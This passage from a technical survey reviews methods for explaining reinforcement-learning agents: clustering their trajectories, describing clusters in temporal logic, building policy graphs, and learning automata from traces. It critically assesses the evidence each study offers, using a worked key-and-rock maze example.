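Rishav and colleagues train a new network to encode the records, but the agent's own network already encodes every state it receives. Remman and Lekkas (2024) clustered those encodings in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*. Their agent plays Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. From some positions the car can drive straight up, and from others it first has to reverse up the left-hand hill to gain energy.

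They ran the trained agent from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network at every step. PaCMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, reduced these to 13. TRACLUS then cut each path through the 13-dimensional space where its direction changed sharply, and grouped the pieces with a version of DBSCAN. The distance used for grouping combines how far apart two pieces lie, how far one is shifted along the other, and the angle between them.

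Without PaCMAP, the method gave 17 clusters, and several of them mixed clearly different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. With PaCMAP, it gave 42 for the same agent and episodes. Only the space in which the program measured distance had changed. TRACLUS also classed many pieces as noise, and Remman and Lekkas assigned each of these to the nearest cluster. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which clusters the steps of language-model agents, instead puts steps that fit no cluster into a single outlier state, whose members may have nothing in common except being unusual.

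The clusters helped to find two mistakes. In one episode, the car began by accelerating right, as if to drive straight up, and then turned back. Forcing it to accelerate left for just the first step raised the total reward from 17 to 22. In another episode, forcing full acceleration to the right for three steps raised the total reward from 37 to 41. The agent loses one point per step, so these changes saved about five and four steps, respectively. This evidence comes from only two episodes, and Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew the game could have found the problems without clustering.

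Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small pilot to test whether people who don't work on reinforcement learning can use such clusters. A variational autoencoder compressed every screen of an Atari game into a short list of numbers from which it could rebuild the image. A version of DBSCAN then grouped screens that were similar in appearance and close in time. For each cluster, the autoencoder turned the median list back into a picture, so the viewer saw an episode as a short series of pictures. The interface showed the series both as a map of connected nodes and along a slider.

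Nine participants watched an animation of an agent playing and picked the matching trajectory from six, shown either as full animations or as condensed versions. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats in any of the five games. Takagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the condensed versions keep the important information, but with nine participants even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. Matching recordings is also easier than predicting what an agent will do next.

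The comments are probably more informative. Most participants liked the slider because they could compare moments without waiting for an animation to loop. One participant found the map helpful for seeing what was similar, but another saw no purpose in it and just skimmed the pictures. A third said that with so many frames missing, "you have to make a mental leap" to connect a cluster with the state of the game.

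Both pipelines add clustering after training. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Semantic Clustering* builds it into the agent's training, partly because t-SNE, a popular method for plotting data in two dimensions, gives unstable plots. This could make new agents easier to interpret, but it can't describe agents already trained without it.

### Grouping by what changed during learning

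Instead of grouping states that look alike, one can draw boundaries where an agent's behaviour has changed most. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, do this for the whole history of an agent's learning. Their program divides the state space into m regions and the training period into n time windows. For each window it works out how often the agent moved from each region to each other region. It then looks for the division with the highest value of

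JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions differ. Here it is high when the agent's movements in different windows are easy to tell apart. The other terms impose a penalty, α or β, for each additional region or window.

The program starts with the whole space as one region. It tries many straight cuts, makes the one that raises the divergence most, and repeats this until no cut raises it by more than α. Then it divides the timeline in the same way. Bewley and colleagues first tried it on 750 episodes of an agent learning to cross a square maze with two walls, at heights 3 and 7. The first cut fell at height 3 and the third at height 7, although the program had no information about the walls. The agent had to learn to get past the walls, so its movements changed most there. The result had 12 regions and 10 time windows.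 It showed, for example, two periods in which the agent kept failing to leave the bottom-left corner, and another in which it often got stuck below the upper wall.

In a second test, a simulated moon lander acted at random for 250 episodes and then learned for another 250. The program placed all the boundaries between time windows in the second half, as it should, because the random policy never changed during the first.

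Each region is defined by a simple rule about the state, such as "height below 3", so a reader can see exactly what belongs to it. But the method can overlook habits that never change. If an agent stayed close to the left wall in every episode, isolating that habit with a cut would gain nothing.

### How many strategies does an agent have?

Bewley and colleagues show that adding regions can be expected to keep raising the divergence, by smaller and smaller amounts. Without the penalty α on the number of regions, the best division would therefore give every state its own region. The figure of 12 regions is partly a result of setting α to 0.05.

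He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, show how far such a setting can move the count. Their testing tool looks for starting states from which an agent earns less than a challenger, a second agent trained on records of the first one's tests. They took the first agent's trajectories from those starting states and grouped them by agglomerative clustering. The distance was *dynamic time warping*, which aligns two sequences before comparing them and lets one pause while the other catches up, so that a slow and a fast version of the same movement come out close. They cut the tree at 10%, 20% and 30% of the greatest merging distance and called each remaining cluster a behavioural pattern. The figures are averages over five runs:

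| Environment | Weak starting states found | Patterns, cut at 10% | Patterns, cut at 20% | Patterns, cut at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 106 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 5,450 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,739 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 1,543 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

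He and colleagues attribute the low count in MountainCar to its simple states and small set of actions, and contrast it with the hundreds of patterns in Walker2D. But the second column shows that at the 10% cut Walker2D has almost as many patterns as trajectories, so the program has hardly grouped anything. Even at 30%, a pattern covers only three or four trajectories on average. An agent that controls many joints never moves in quite the same way twice, and the clustering may be counting small variations in a few gaits as separate patterns, so it would be wrong to tell a developer that this agent has 445 strategies.

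CartPole shows this more clearly, because its count falls from 100 to about 4 over the same range of cuts. Depending on the cut, CartPole is either far more varied than MountainCar or about as varied. The cuts are also relative to the greatest merging distance in each environment, so a few very unusual trajectories can raise that distance and lower the count for the rest.

Remman and Lekkas found 17 or 42 clusters in a version of MountainCar, where He and colleagues found three or four patterns. The agents differed, so the numbers needn't match, but most of the gap probably comes from the size of the unit being grouped. He and colleagues grouped whole episodes by the car's states, while Remman and Lekkas grouped pieces of episodes by the network's internal signals. A car that backs up once and then climbs follows one pattern in the first study but passes through several clusters in the second.

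A count of an agent's strategies is therefore meaningful only together with the unit, the distance and the cut used to produce it. MountainCar's count barely changes when the cut triples, which suggests that its trajectories fall into a few well-separated clusters. Hopper's falls from 1,030 to 57, so no single count in that range is very reliable. He and colleagues report the count at several settings, which lets readers see how stable it is.

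Automatic rules for choosing the number of clusters are of limited help. Sequeira and colleagues take the number with the highest Caliński–Harabasz score, which compares how far apart the clusters are with how spread out each one is. This finds the best-separated grouping for a given distance measure, but doesn't test whether that distance measure is sensible. *TREX* (2026), which explains agents with several competing objectives, uses k-means and reports that its results are sensitive to both the encoding of trajectories and the clustering. In *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which studies how language models solve problems, a statistical model chooses the number of fine-grained groups. The researchers then decide the final number by reading sample solutions and merging groups that follow the same procedure.

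Another option is to define "the same strategy" by its consequences. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) does this for language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Two solutions count as one strategy if training on either would also reinforce the other, and if the two have nearly the same effect on all the remaining solutions. A threshold ε sets how similar these effects must be, so this definition has an adjustable parameter too. But the paper compares the clusters with an external reference, the solution methods that a second language model recognised in the same texts, and reports that the two correspond. The definition also allows strategies to overlap, because a solution can be close to two others that aren't close to each other, just as XKRD lies between the other two winning traces in the maze.

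*BXRL* offers an alternative to counting clusters by letting the user define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy. The number measures how strongly the policy shows that behaviour. For example, "How often does this agent fetch the key before blowing up the rock?" has a definite answer, however many clusters a program would find. But someone has to think of the behaviour first, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

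### Giving the clusters names

A clustering program outputs numbered groups, and usually a person looks at samples from each group and writes a label, as Rishav and colleagues did with "crossing lava". This is quick and often works well, but people can easily find a story that fits a handful of examples. Rishav and colleagues found it hard to confirm by eye what some clusters mean, including the lava-grid cluster they had labelled "stuck at obstacle/wall". One simple check would be to give a second person the labels and some unsorted segments, and see whether that person puts the segments in the same groups.

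Sequeira and colleagues have a program write the description instead, as a formula in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about the order and duration of events. Its basic statements are yes-or-no features of each time step, such as "the agent is attacking". The usual AND, OR and NOT combine them, and four operators refer to time:

- X(a): a is true at the next step.
- F(a): a is true at some step from now on.
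- G(a): a is true at every step from now on.
- U(a, b): b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step until then.

Trained agents are seldom perfectly consistent. If an agent performs an action 95% of the time, G(action) is false, even though "it always does this" would be a reasonable summary. Sequeira and colleagues therefore add soft versions of the operators. G[0.9](a) requires a to be true at least 90% of the time, and U[0.9](a, b) requires a to be true at least 90% of the time until b happens. Formulas can also cover a limited period, such as the next ten steps.

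The program searches for formulas that characterise the traces in each cluster, using a method based on the principle of maximum entropy. The search has to do more than find formulas that are true of every trace, since "the agent either attacks or doesn't" is always true but uninformative. In the StarCraft battles, Sequeira and colleagues judged the resulting descriptions consistent, meaningful and easy to understand.

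In the maze, the Sequence Graph Transform grouped KXRD with XKRD. A formula for that cluster could be

F(door) AND U(NOT rock, key)

The formula means that the player opens the door at some point and doesn't blow up the rock before collecting the key. Both traces in the cluster satisfy it, and XRKD does not. A program can check thousands of traces against the formula and report what share of each cluster satisfies it, which isn't possible with a label like "careful play".

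The formula can only mention features that someone chose to record, so the problem of the alphabet arises here too. It also allows the order DKXR, although no player could open the door first. Ruling out that order requires another condition, such as U(NOT door, key), but the two traces satisfy many such conditions equally well.

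## Linking clusters into a policy graph

Clustering produces a list of behaviours, such as exploring, getting stuck at walls and heading for a goal. A *policy graph* also shows which of these tends to follow which. Each node is a cluster, and each arrow is labelled with the probability that the agent moves from one cluster to another.

### Counting the moves

To build the graph, a program first replaces every step of every trajectory with the name of its cluster. It then counts how often cluster v comes straight after cluster u, and divides by the number of moves out of u:

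P(v | u) = count(u, v) / total count out of u

Suppose a clustering program has found three behaviours in a small grid world: exploring (E), stuck at a wall (W) and going for the goal (G). Three invented episodes, each of which reaches the goal, look like this:

- E E W E G G
- E W W E E G
- E E G W E G

The program adds an extra node for the end of the episode and counts the moves. The probabilities are in brackets:

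| From | to E | to W | to G | to end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 (0.33) | 2 (0.22) | 4 (0.44) | 0 | 9 |
| W | 3 (0.75) | 1 (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 1 (0.20) | 1 (0.20) | 3 (0.60) | 5 |

Some methods first merge repeated steps, so that "E E W" becomes "E W". The arrows then give the probability of each change of behaviour, but the graph no longer shows how long a behaviour lasts. In this version, G leads to the end with probability 0.75 and to W with probability 0.25. Without the end node, the only recorded move out of G would be to W, and it would look as if going for the goal always ended at a wall.

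Many policy graphs also label each arrow with an action a and the probability P(v, a | u) that the agent, starting in u, takes that action and arrives in v. A user can then look up what the agent usually does in a given situation, or list the situations in which it usually takes a given action.

### When the past matters

Multiplying the probabilities along a path requires the *first-order Markov assumption* that the next node depends only on the current node. This assumption can fail for clusters even if it holds for the full states of the environment, because a cluster may leave out part of the state that affects where the agent goes next.

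The maze provides an example. Suppose the three winning traces, KXRD, XKRD and XRKD, are equally common, and each node represents the latest event. Counting the moves gives these probabilities:

| From | to K | to X | to R | to D | to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K (key) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X (explosive) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| R (rock) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
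| D (door) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The most probable path through this graph is explosive, rock, door, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. In that path the player opens the door without fetching the key. Another path goes straight from the key to the door (11%), although the rock is still in the way. The three real ways to win have a probability of about 5% each, so the other 85% belongs to paths that no player took.

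Every arrow in the graph is correct, but node K combines three different histories. A player who has only the key goes on to fetch the explosive, one who already has the explosive blows up the rock, and one who has already blown up the rock opens the door. If each node recorded everything the player had done so far, regardless of order, the graph would need seven nodes instead of five (not counting the end) and would give each real path its true probability of one third.

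However, as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, the more specific a node is, the less often it occurs in the records and the less reliable its probabilities are. In their method, a user proposes a desire, such as delivering soup in the cooking game Overcooked, and the program adds up the probabilities of all paths from the current node to nodes where that desire is fulfilled. The total is the strength of the agent's "intention". The user also sets a threshold below which the program disregards an intention. A higher threshold makes the remaining explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

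The same sum applied to the five-node maze graph would give a winning player a 70% chance of ever collecting the key, when the true figure is 100%. The Overcooked nodes include what the agent is holding, which should prevent this mistake, but they could still be missing a different fact about the past.

### From abstract policy graphs to CAPS

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *abstract policy graph*, which condenses a whole policy so that a person can see each decision together with what is likely to follow. Their program first groups states by the action the agent chooses. It then splits the groups using yes-or-no features of the state, such as "has the key". The importance of a feature within a group is the size of

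(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the fractions of states in those two sets. A state's value is the return the agent can expect from it. If half the states in a group have the key, and their average value is 8 while the average for the rest is 2, the importance is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The program keeps splitting on the most important feature until no importance exceeds a chosen limit. Two states in the same group therefore share an action and have similar values, but what happens after them can still differ.

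Topin and Veloso stated the Markov assumption explicitly and tested it. In their test world, the agent makes a product from parts that it has to make first. With 15 items, this world has 32,768 states. They used the graph to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead and compared the predictions with the true probabilities. When the outcome of each action was certain, the predictions were consistently correct. When making an item used up its parts only some of the time, accuracy fell steadily with each further step but never collapsed. They concluded that the assumption was reasonable.

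This was a fairly easy test because each state listed every item the agent had, and the policies came from value iteration, an exact calculation over all states, rather than from a neural network. But the graphs stayed small. As the number of states grew from 32 to over a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

The nodes had no descriptions, though, so a reader could see the structure of the behaviour without knowing what each node meant. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* with a system called CAPS. It takes at most 500 recorded steps, scatters artificial points evenly among them, and trains a decision tree to distinguish the two. The tree's branches mark out the regions where recorded steps are dense. Cutting the tree closer to its root gives a smaller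 graph. CAPS picks the height that best balances the number of nodes against errors in the estimated values of the states and uncertainty about which action the agent takes in each node.

To describe the nodes in text, a user writes simple statements, such as "moving left slowly", and a program checks which are true of each state. CAPS keeps the statements that are true of a large enough share of the states in a node. It joins them with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or". An earlier method required a statement to be true of every state in the node. In one case from the pole-balancing game CartPole, that method produced no description, while CAPS produced a rather vague one, in which the pole was upright and the cart was moving in either direction, somewhere on the left or in the middle.

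Liu and colleagues measured *fidelity*, the share of steps on which the graph predicts the action the agent takes. Over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments, CAPS matched or beat Topin and Veloso's method and an older one by Zahavy and colleagues, except in Cliffworld, where the policy was so regular that Topin and Veloso's method could more or less memorise it.

In a study, 163 online workers each saw a picture from the game Mountain Car and were asked which node it belonged to. After learning the right answer, they had to say what the agent would do next.

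| Explanation | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but the detailed results are the ones above. They are good evidence for labelling nodes with text but weaker evidence for the clustering, because neither of the rival graphs had any text, and matching a picture to an unlabelled node is close to guesswork.

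In a second study, students could ask "what if" questions about the agent. In a grid world, confidence in understanding the agent rose for 29% of participants and fell for 20%. In Mountain Car, it rose for 48% and fell for 18%. The abstract again gives a higher figure, 68.2%.

### What a fidelity score can miss

Fidelity tests one step at a time. Before each prediction, the program looks up the agent's actual node, so errors don't build up along a path. In the five-node maze graph, the most probable next node is correct for 10 of the 15 moves in the three winning traces, counting the start and the end. But following the most probable nodes from the start gives the path explosive, rock, door, which is impossible.

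A harder test is to use the graph to choose actions in the game. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) reports this test in CartPole, with nodes made from handwritten statements about the cart and pole. An agent that picked its actions from the graph succeeded in 78.16% of episodes, and the original agent in 78.65%. But the correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26, and it was 0.55 for the movement of the pole. Two agents can evidently succeed about equally often while moving the cart quite differently, so a similar success rate is weak evidence that the graph describes how the original agent plays.

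The same paper compares two kinds of graph in Overcooked, where two agents cook and deliver soup together. A "greedy" graph keeps only the most common action at each node, while a "stochastic" one keeps the probability of every action. Agents that followed the greedy graphs beat the original agents in two of the five kitchens but could not function in a third. Agents that followed the stochastic graphs stayed closer to the originals, and the paper recommends these graphs for explanations. A greedy graph is easier to read, but it removes the agent's hesitations and mistakes, which a developer may be looking for.

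The nodes also have to contain the right facts. In the kitchen where each agent could reach only some of the equipment, the graph-based agents did well only when their nodes included their partner's position.

### Training the agent to fit the graph

Later work tried to form better groups. *ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023), for example, used a neural network's attention mechanism. *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, changes the agent instead. It builds on the finding that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity. The agent trains on abstracted states, so it receives the same input for every state in a group and can't respond to differences within the group. The method then clusters the abstracted states so that the agent takes the same action in every state in a cluster.

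Fidelity was up to 26.63% higher than with the best earlier method, and people predicted the agent's behaviour 35.7% more accurately on average. The paper describes the rewards as "competitive".

The drawback is that the graph describes a new agent. Someone who wants to know why an agent already in use keeps failing can't find out from a retrained one, because retraining may have removed the fault or replaced it with another. Similar rewards don't show that the two agents behave alike either, as the CartPole comparison illustrates. ATA makes more sense for a developer who hasn't yet trained an agent and is willing to restrict what it can respond to in order to get a clearer graph.

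### Behavior Graphs for robots

Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, return to describing the agent as it is. Their robot arms learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the method needs only the trajectories, a record of which ones succeeded, and a way to turn each step into numbers. It has five stages:

1. **Encode.** The part of the robot's own network that processes its observations turns each step into a list of numbers.
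2. **Smooth.** Single steps are noisy, so the program averages the lists over a short window that slides along the trajectory.
3. **Cluster.** UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions, shortens the lists. K-means then sorts the windows into K behaviours.
4. **Merge.** Neighbouring windows with the same behaviour become one segment, so no node has an arrow to itself.
5. **Connect.** The program adds nodes for start, success and failure, counts the moves between nodes and normalises the counts.

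A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then writes a caption for each behaviour from a sheet of sample pictures. In a second pass, it checks that the captions make sense together.

The outcome nodes help users decide what the robot should practise. For each behaviour, the program calculates the share of episodes containing it that succeeded. Common behaviours that often end in failure are good candidates for new demonstrations. A user can also click on a node or an arrow to watch the episodes that contain it, starting from the relevant moment.

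To test whether this leads to better decisions, Bauer and colleagues gave 18 people 60 recorded attempts at each of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. Participants chose which demonstrations to collect next. The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option and retrained the robot on each set, so they knew how good each choice was. Participants analysed one task with a graph and another with a video browser, then chose one of the two tools for the third.

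Sixteen of the 18 participants picked the graph. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the time pressure at 38.7 with the graph and 64.8 with videos, and the effort at 38.1 and 61.0. Their choices were about equally good with either format. The average gap between the chosen option and the best one was 0.9 percentage points larger with the graph, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points smaller to 8.5 points larger. Bauer and colleagues infer that the graph loses a negligible amount of information, but the interval is wide enough that a moderate loss is still possible. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference to the robot's success rate, so that task was a weak test of how well participants chose.

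The second use is estimating a robot's progress through a task. Each behaviour counts for a share of the total progress equal to its average share of the time in successful episodes. If reaching takes 20% of the time, grasping 30% and placing 50%, a robot halfway through placing has made 20 + 30 + 25 = 75% progress. The next table compares this method with a small neural network trained on the same encodings and with two estimators based on vision-language models, averaged over 43 datasets (41 for the last column).

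| Method | Agreement with true order (1 is perfect) | Average error | Telling success from failure (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior graph | 0.945 | 0.072 | 0.802 |
| Small network | 0.769 | 0.155 | 0.804 |
| Robometer | 0.625 | 0.197 | 0.824 |
| TOPReward | 0.609 | 0.236 | 0.700 |

The first two measures compare each estimate with a straight line from the start to the end of a successful episode. This suits the graph method, which draws a straight line within each segment using the segment's end time. Because it needs that end time, the method would have to be changed before it could monitor a robot live. The graph method has no such advantage in telling success from failure, and Robometer does slightly better at that. The graph method's estimate doesn't use the probabilities on the arrows, so its accuracy is evidence for the clusters and their usual order but not for the transitions.

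The evidence for the clusters is also mixed. Bauer and colleagues compared the segments with the moments when the gripper opened or closed, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement. Encodings from the robot's own network averaged 0.226, compared with 0.132 for joint and gripper readings and 0.113 for a general-purpose image model. However, the network's encodings scored 0.160 when UMAP reduced their dimensions and 0.264 with no reduction. The researchers kept UMAP because they found its graphs easiest to read. They treat the number of behaviours, K, largely as the user's choice of how much detail to see.

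Bauer and colleagues also write that it is "not always clear" whether the Markov assumption holds. As an alternative, they offer a *prefix tree*, which has a separate node for each distinct beginning of an episode, so the probability of a path is the share of episodes that followed it. They consider the choice between graph and tree a matter of visual preference, since the rest of their method works with either. The success rates and progress estimates do work with either, but the ranking of paths can change completely. In the maze, the most probable path in the five-node graph (explosive, rock, door) doesn't appear in the tree.

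The tree grows with every new order of events. The three winning traces need 11 nodes after the start, compared with four in the graph. To keep larger trees readable, Bauer and colleagues hide branches that fewer than 2% of episodes follow. If an agent had a hundred equally common ways to finish a task, this would hide the end of every one. The tree also repeats endings that different traces share. A player who has the key and the explosive always blows up the rock and then opens the door, but the tree shows this ending twice, once for players who fetched the key first and once for those who fetched the explosive first.

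## Learning automata from traces

Merging the repeated endings in a prefix tree produces a smaller graph called a *finite automaton*. Like a policy graph, an automaton consists of nodes and arrows, but a node can represent anything about the past that affects what comes next, not just the latest event or the current behaviour. For example, a node could represent "has both the key and the explosive, fetched in either order". The main difficulty is deciding which branches to merge.

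### Replay fitness and precision

An automaton is a tuple ⟨Q, A, δ, q₀, F⟩. Q is a finite set of states, A is the event alphabet, q₀ is the starting state and F is the set of accepting states. δ(q, a) gives the next state when the automaton reads symbol a in state q, and is undefined for some pairs. The automaton accepts a trace if it can read every symbol and finishes in a state in F.

Replay fitness is the share of a trace's symbols that the automaton can read before it gets stuck, averaged over all the traces in a dataset. An automaton that contains only the path KXRD scores 1 on KXRD and 0.5 on KXDR, where it gets stuck halfway. It scores 0 on XKRD, which is a real way to win, because its start state has no arrow for X. An early deviation therefore lowers the score much more than a late one.

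An automaton with one state and a loop for every symbol accepts every trace, so it has perfect fitness but describes nothing about the agent's behaviour. Measuring precision, the share of invalid sequences that an automaton rejects, exposes this problem because the one-state automaton scores zero. The measurement requires invalid sequences, and no list of them exists for most agents, so Cho and colleagues generate sequences at random or shuffle real traces.

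### What examples alone can't settle

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner can identify a language (a set of sequences) from examples of its members alone. The learner sees one example after another, every member appears eventually, and the learner may change its guess after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for every language that a finite automaton can describe.

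A hypothetical agent takes some wrong turns (W) and then leaves through the door (D), and its records contain WD, WWD and WWWD. These records fit both "at most three wrong turns" and "any number of wrong turns". A learner that guesses "any number" will never discover a limit of three, because no record can contradict the guess, while one that always guesses the highest number seen so far will never settle on a rule if there is no limit. Gold's proof shows that every compromise between the two fails on some language.

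A negative example, meaning a sequence known to be impossible, would help. If the learner were given WWWWD as a negative example, it could rule out "any number". But trajectories contain only what did happen. A lost episode counts as a negative example when learning a description of how to win the game, but not when learning a description of the agent, because losing is part of how the agent behaves.

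### Asking questions with L*

If the agent can still be run, a learner can query it as well as read recorded traces. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* tries a chosen sequence and records the result. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and requests a counterexample if it isn't.

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, explains L* with a coffee machine that serves coffee only after an even number of coins. L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each experiment. At first it has two experiments, inserting a coin and pressing the button. The machine gives the same responses at the start and after one coin, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state. A test then finds a counterexample, since four coins and a press of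 the button produce coffee. From the counterexample, L* derives a third experiment, a coin followed by the button, and the table grows:

| History | Coin | Button | Coin, then button |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | beep | reset | beep, reset |
| one coin | beep | reset | beep, coffee |
| two coins | beep | coffee | beep, reset |

The three rows differ, and every longer history gives a row that matches one of them, so the automaton has three states. Two histories lead to the same state if nothing that happens afterwards distinguishes them.

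With k possible inputs, n states and a longest counterexample of length m, the number of membership queries grows in the worst case as kn² + n log m, which is manageable. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody has the true automaton to compare with, so in practice a tester tries many sequences and looks for a mismatch. One testing method guarantees a correct answer, but it needs a known upper limit on the number of states and can require exponentially many tests. L* therefore solves only part of Gold's problem, because it can get negative examples but untested behaviour can still differ from the automaton.

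Querying also takes time. Muškardin could learn a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about a second, but learning a three-state model of a real messaging protocol took about 260 seconds, mostly spent waiting for answers. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) rejects L* for agents that operate live software because nobody can run them thousands of times to build a model. It learns from two to ten recorded runs instead.

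A game-playing agent in a fast simulator is a better candidate, but an experimenter still can't easily stage every input sequence, because the inputs are observations that the game has to produce. Many policies also choose actions at random, so the same query can get different answers. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) extends the algorithm to random systems by sampling, which multiplies the number of runs needed.

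### Merging the maze's prefix tree

Methods that only read recorded traces usually start from the prefix tree. For the traces KXRD, XKRD and XRKD, the tree has 12 nodes: the root, K, KX, KXR, KXRD, X, XK, XKR, XKRD, XR, XRK and XRKD. It accepts only the recorded traces and their beginnings, so it would reject any new behaviour, however reasonable.

Cho and colleagues generalise by merging all nodes that the same event leads to. K, XK and XRK all end in K, so they become one state. This reduces the 12 nodes to five states (the start, K, X, R and D), all of which are accepting.

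This automaton has the same arrows as the five-node policy graph of the maze, so it accepts the same impossible paths. One is KD, in which the player opens the door with the rock still in the way. The first arrow of KD comes from the trace KXRD and the second from XRKD, where the player had already blown up the rock. The automaton also accepts XRD, and it can alternate between K and X forever.

The usual measures barely reflect this problem. The automaton has a replay fitness of 1 on all three wins. Of the 24 possible orders of the four events, it accepts only the three real ones, so a test with shuffled traces would give it a precision of 100%. It accepts 15 of the 256 possible four-letter sequences, so a test with random sequences would give it about 95%. Neither test includes KD, because shuffled traces contain all four events and the random sequences all have four letters.

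The construction then drops any arrow seen only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. If each trace occurs at least twice, nothing is dropped, so KD remains. If each occurs only once, every arrow into K is dropped, and the only path left to the door is XRD, which no player took. This step is meant to remove one-off digressions from large datasets, and it can't repair a merge that mixed up two histories.

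### Better reasons to merge

*k-Tails*, introduced by Biermann and Feldman in 1972, merges two nodes if exactly the same sequences of up to k events can follow them. In the maze, k = 1 is enough. Only R can follow KX or XK, so they merge. Only D can follow KXR, XKR or XRK, so they merge too, as do the three endings. The resulting automaton has seven states and accepts only the three wins and their beginnings. It no longer accepts KD, because K on its own leads only to X and so stays separate from XRK. The seven states match what the player has collected and used so far, although the algorithm was given no information about keys or rocks.

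The maze suits k-Tails because its traces are short and free of chance variation. In long traces, few nodes have exactly the same futures, so k-Tails merges few of them.

*RPNI*, from Oncina and García in the early 1990s, relies on negative examples. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes it within a general scheme for merging states. The algorithm starts at the root and keeps a set of states it has found to be distinct. It tries to merge each neighbouring node with one of them. If both nodes have an arrow for the same symbol, the targets of those arrows must merge too, or the automaton would have two possible next states for that symbol. RPNI accepts the first merge that contradicts no example. If every merge contradicts an example, it adds the node to the set. A variant called EDSM compares the possible merges and chooses the one with the most evidence.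 If KD were marked as impossible, either algorithm would avoid the bad merge. Without negative examples, no merge causes a contradiction, and the whole tree can collapse into one state.

*Alergia*, from Carrasco and Oncina in 1994, uses how often things happen. Suppose the recorded traces pass through one node n₁ times, and a certain event comes next f₁ times. For another node the counts are n₂ and f₂. The two nodes are compatible on that event if

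|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/ε))

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample proportion is likely to be from the true one. Alergia merges the nodes if they pass this test for every event and the nodes after them pass it too. It then turns the combined counts into probabilities. A smaller ε makes the bound larger, which leads to more merging.

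In an invented example, the agent goes to the rock next in 60% of cases after one history and in 30% after another, a difference of 0.30. With ε = 0.05 and 20 visits to each node, the bound is 0.61, so the nodes merge. With 200 visits each, the bound is 0.19 and the nodes stay separate. With seven or fewer visits each, the bound is above 1, so the nodes pass the test even if the agent always goes to the rock after one history and never after the other.

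Alergia avoids Gold's result by also assuming that the traces are random samples from one fixed process. Under that assumption, an event that never occurs in thousands of samples is probably rare or impossible. If a finite automaton did produce the traces, Alergia finds it given enough data, though the amount needed depends on the case. Von Berg and Aichernig tried it on a simulated car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. From 200 random sequences of 10 to 20 steps, Alergia merged states too readily and got one state wrong. A stricter version also made one mistake, merging the faulty armed state with the working one, so the model contained less information about how to reproduce the fault.

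### Automata of language-model agents

The largest comparison is the one by Cho and colleagues, on twelve datasets of language-model agents. They built each automaton from 80% of the traces and measured replay fitness on the rest. Their automata had 7 to 43 states and a fitness of at least 0.997 on every dataset. The table gives the number of states on five of them:

| Dataset | Cho and colleagues | Alergia | k-Tails, k = 1 | k-Tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
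|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 10 | 10 | 23 | 54 | 11,631 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 7 | 24 | 70 | 803 | 21,255 |
| tau2-bench (telecoms help desk) | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897 |

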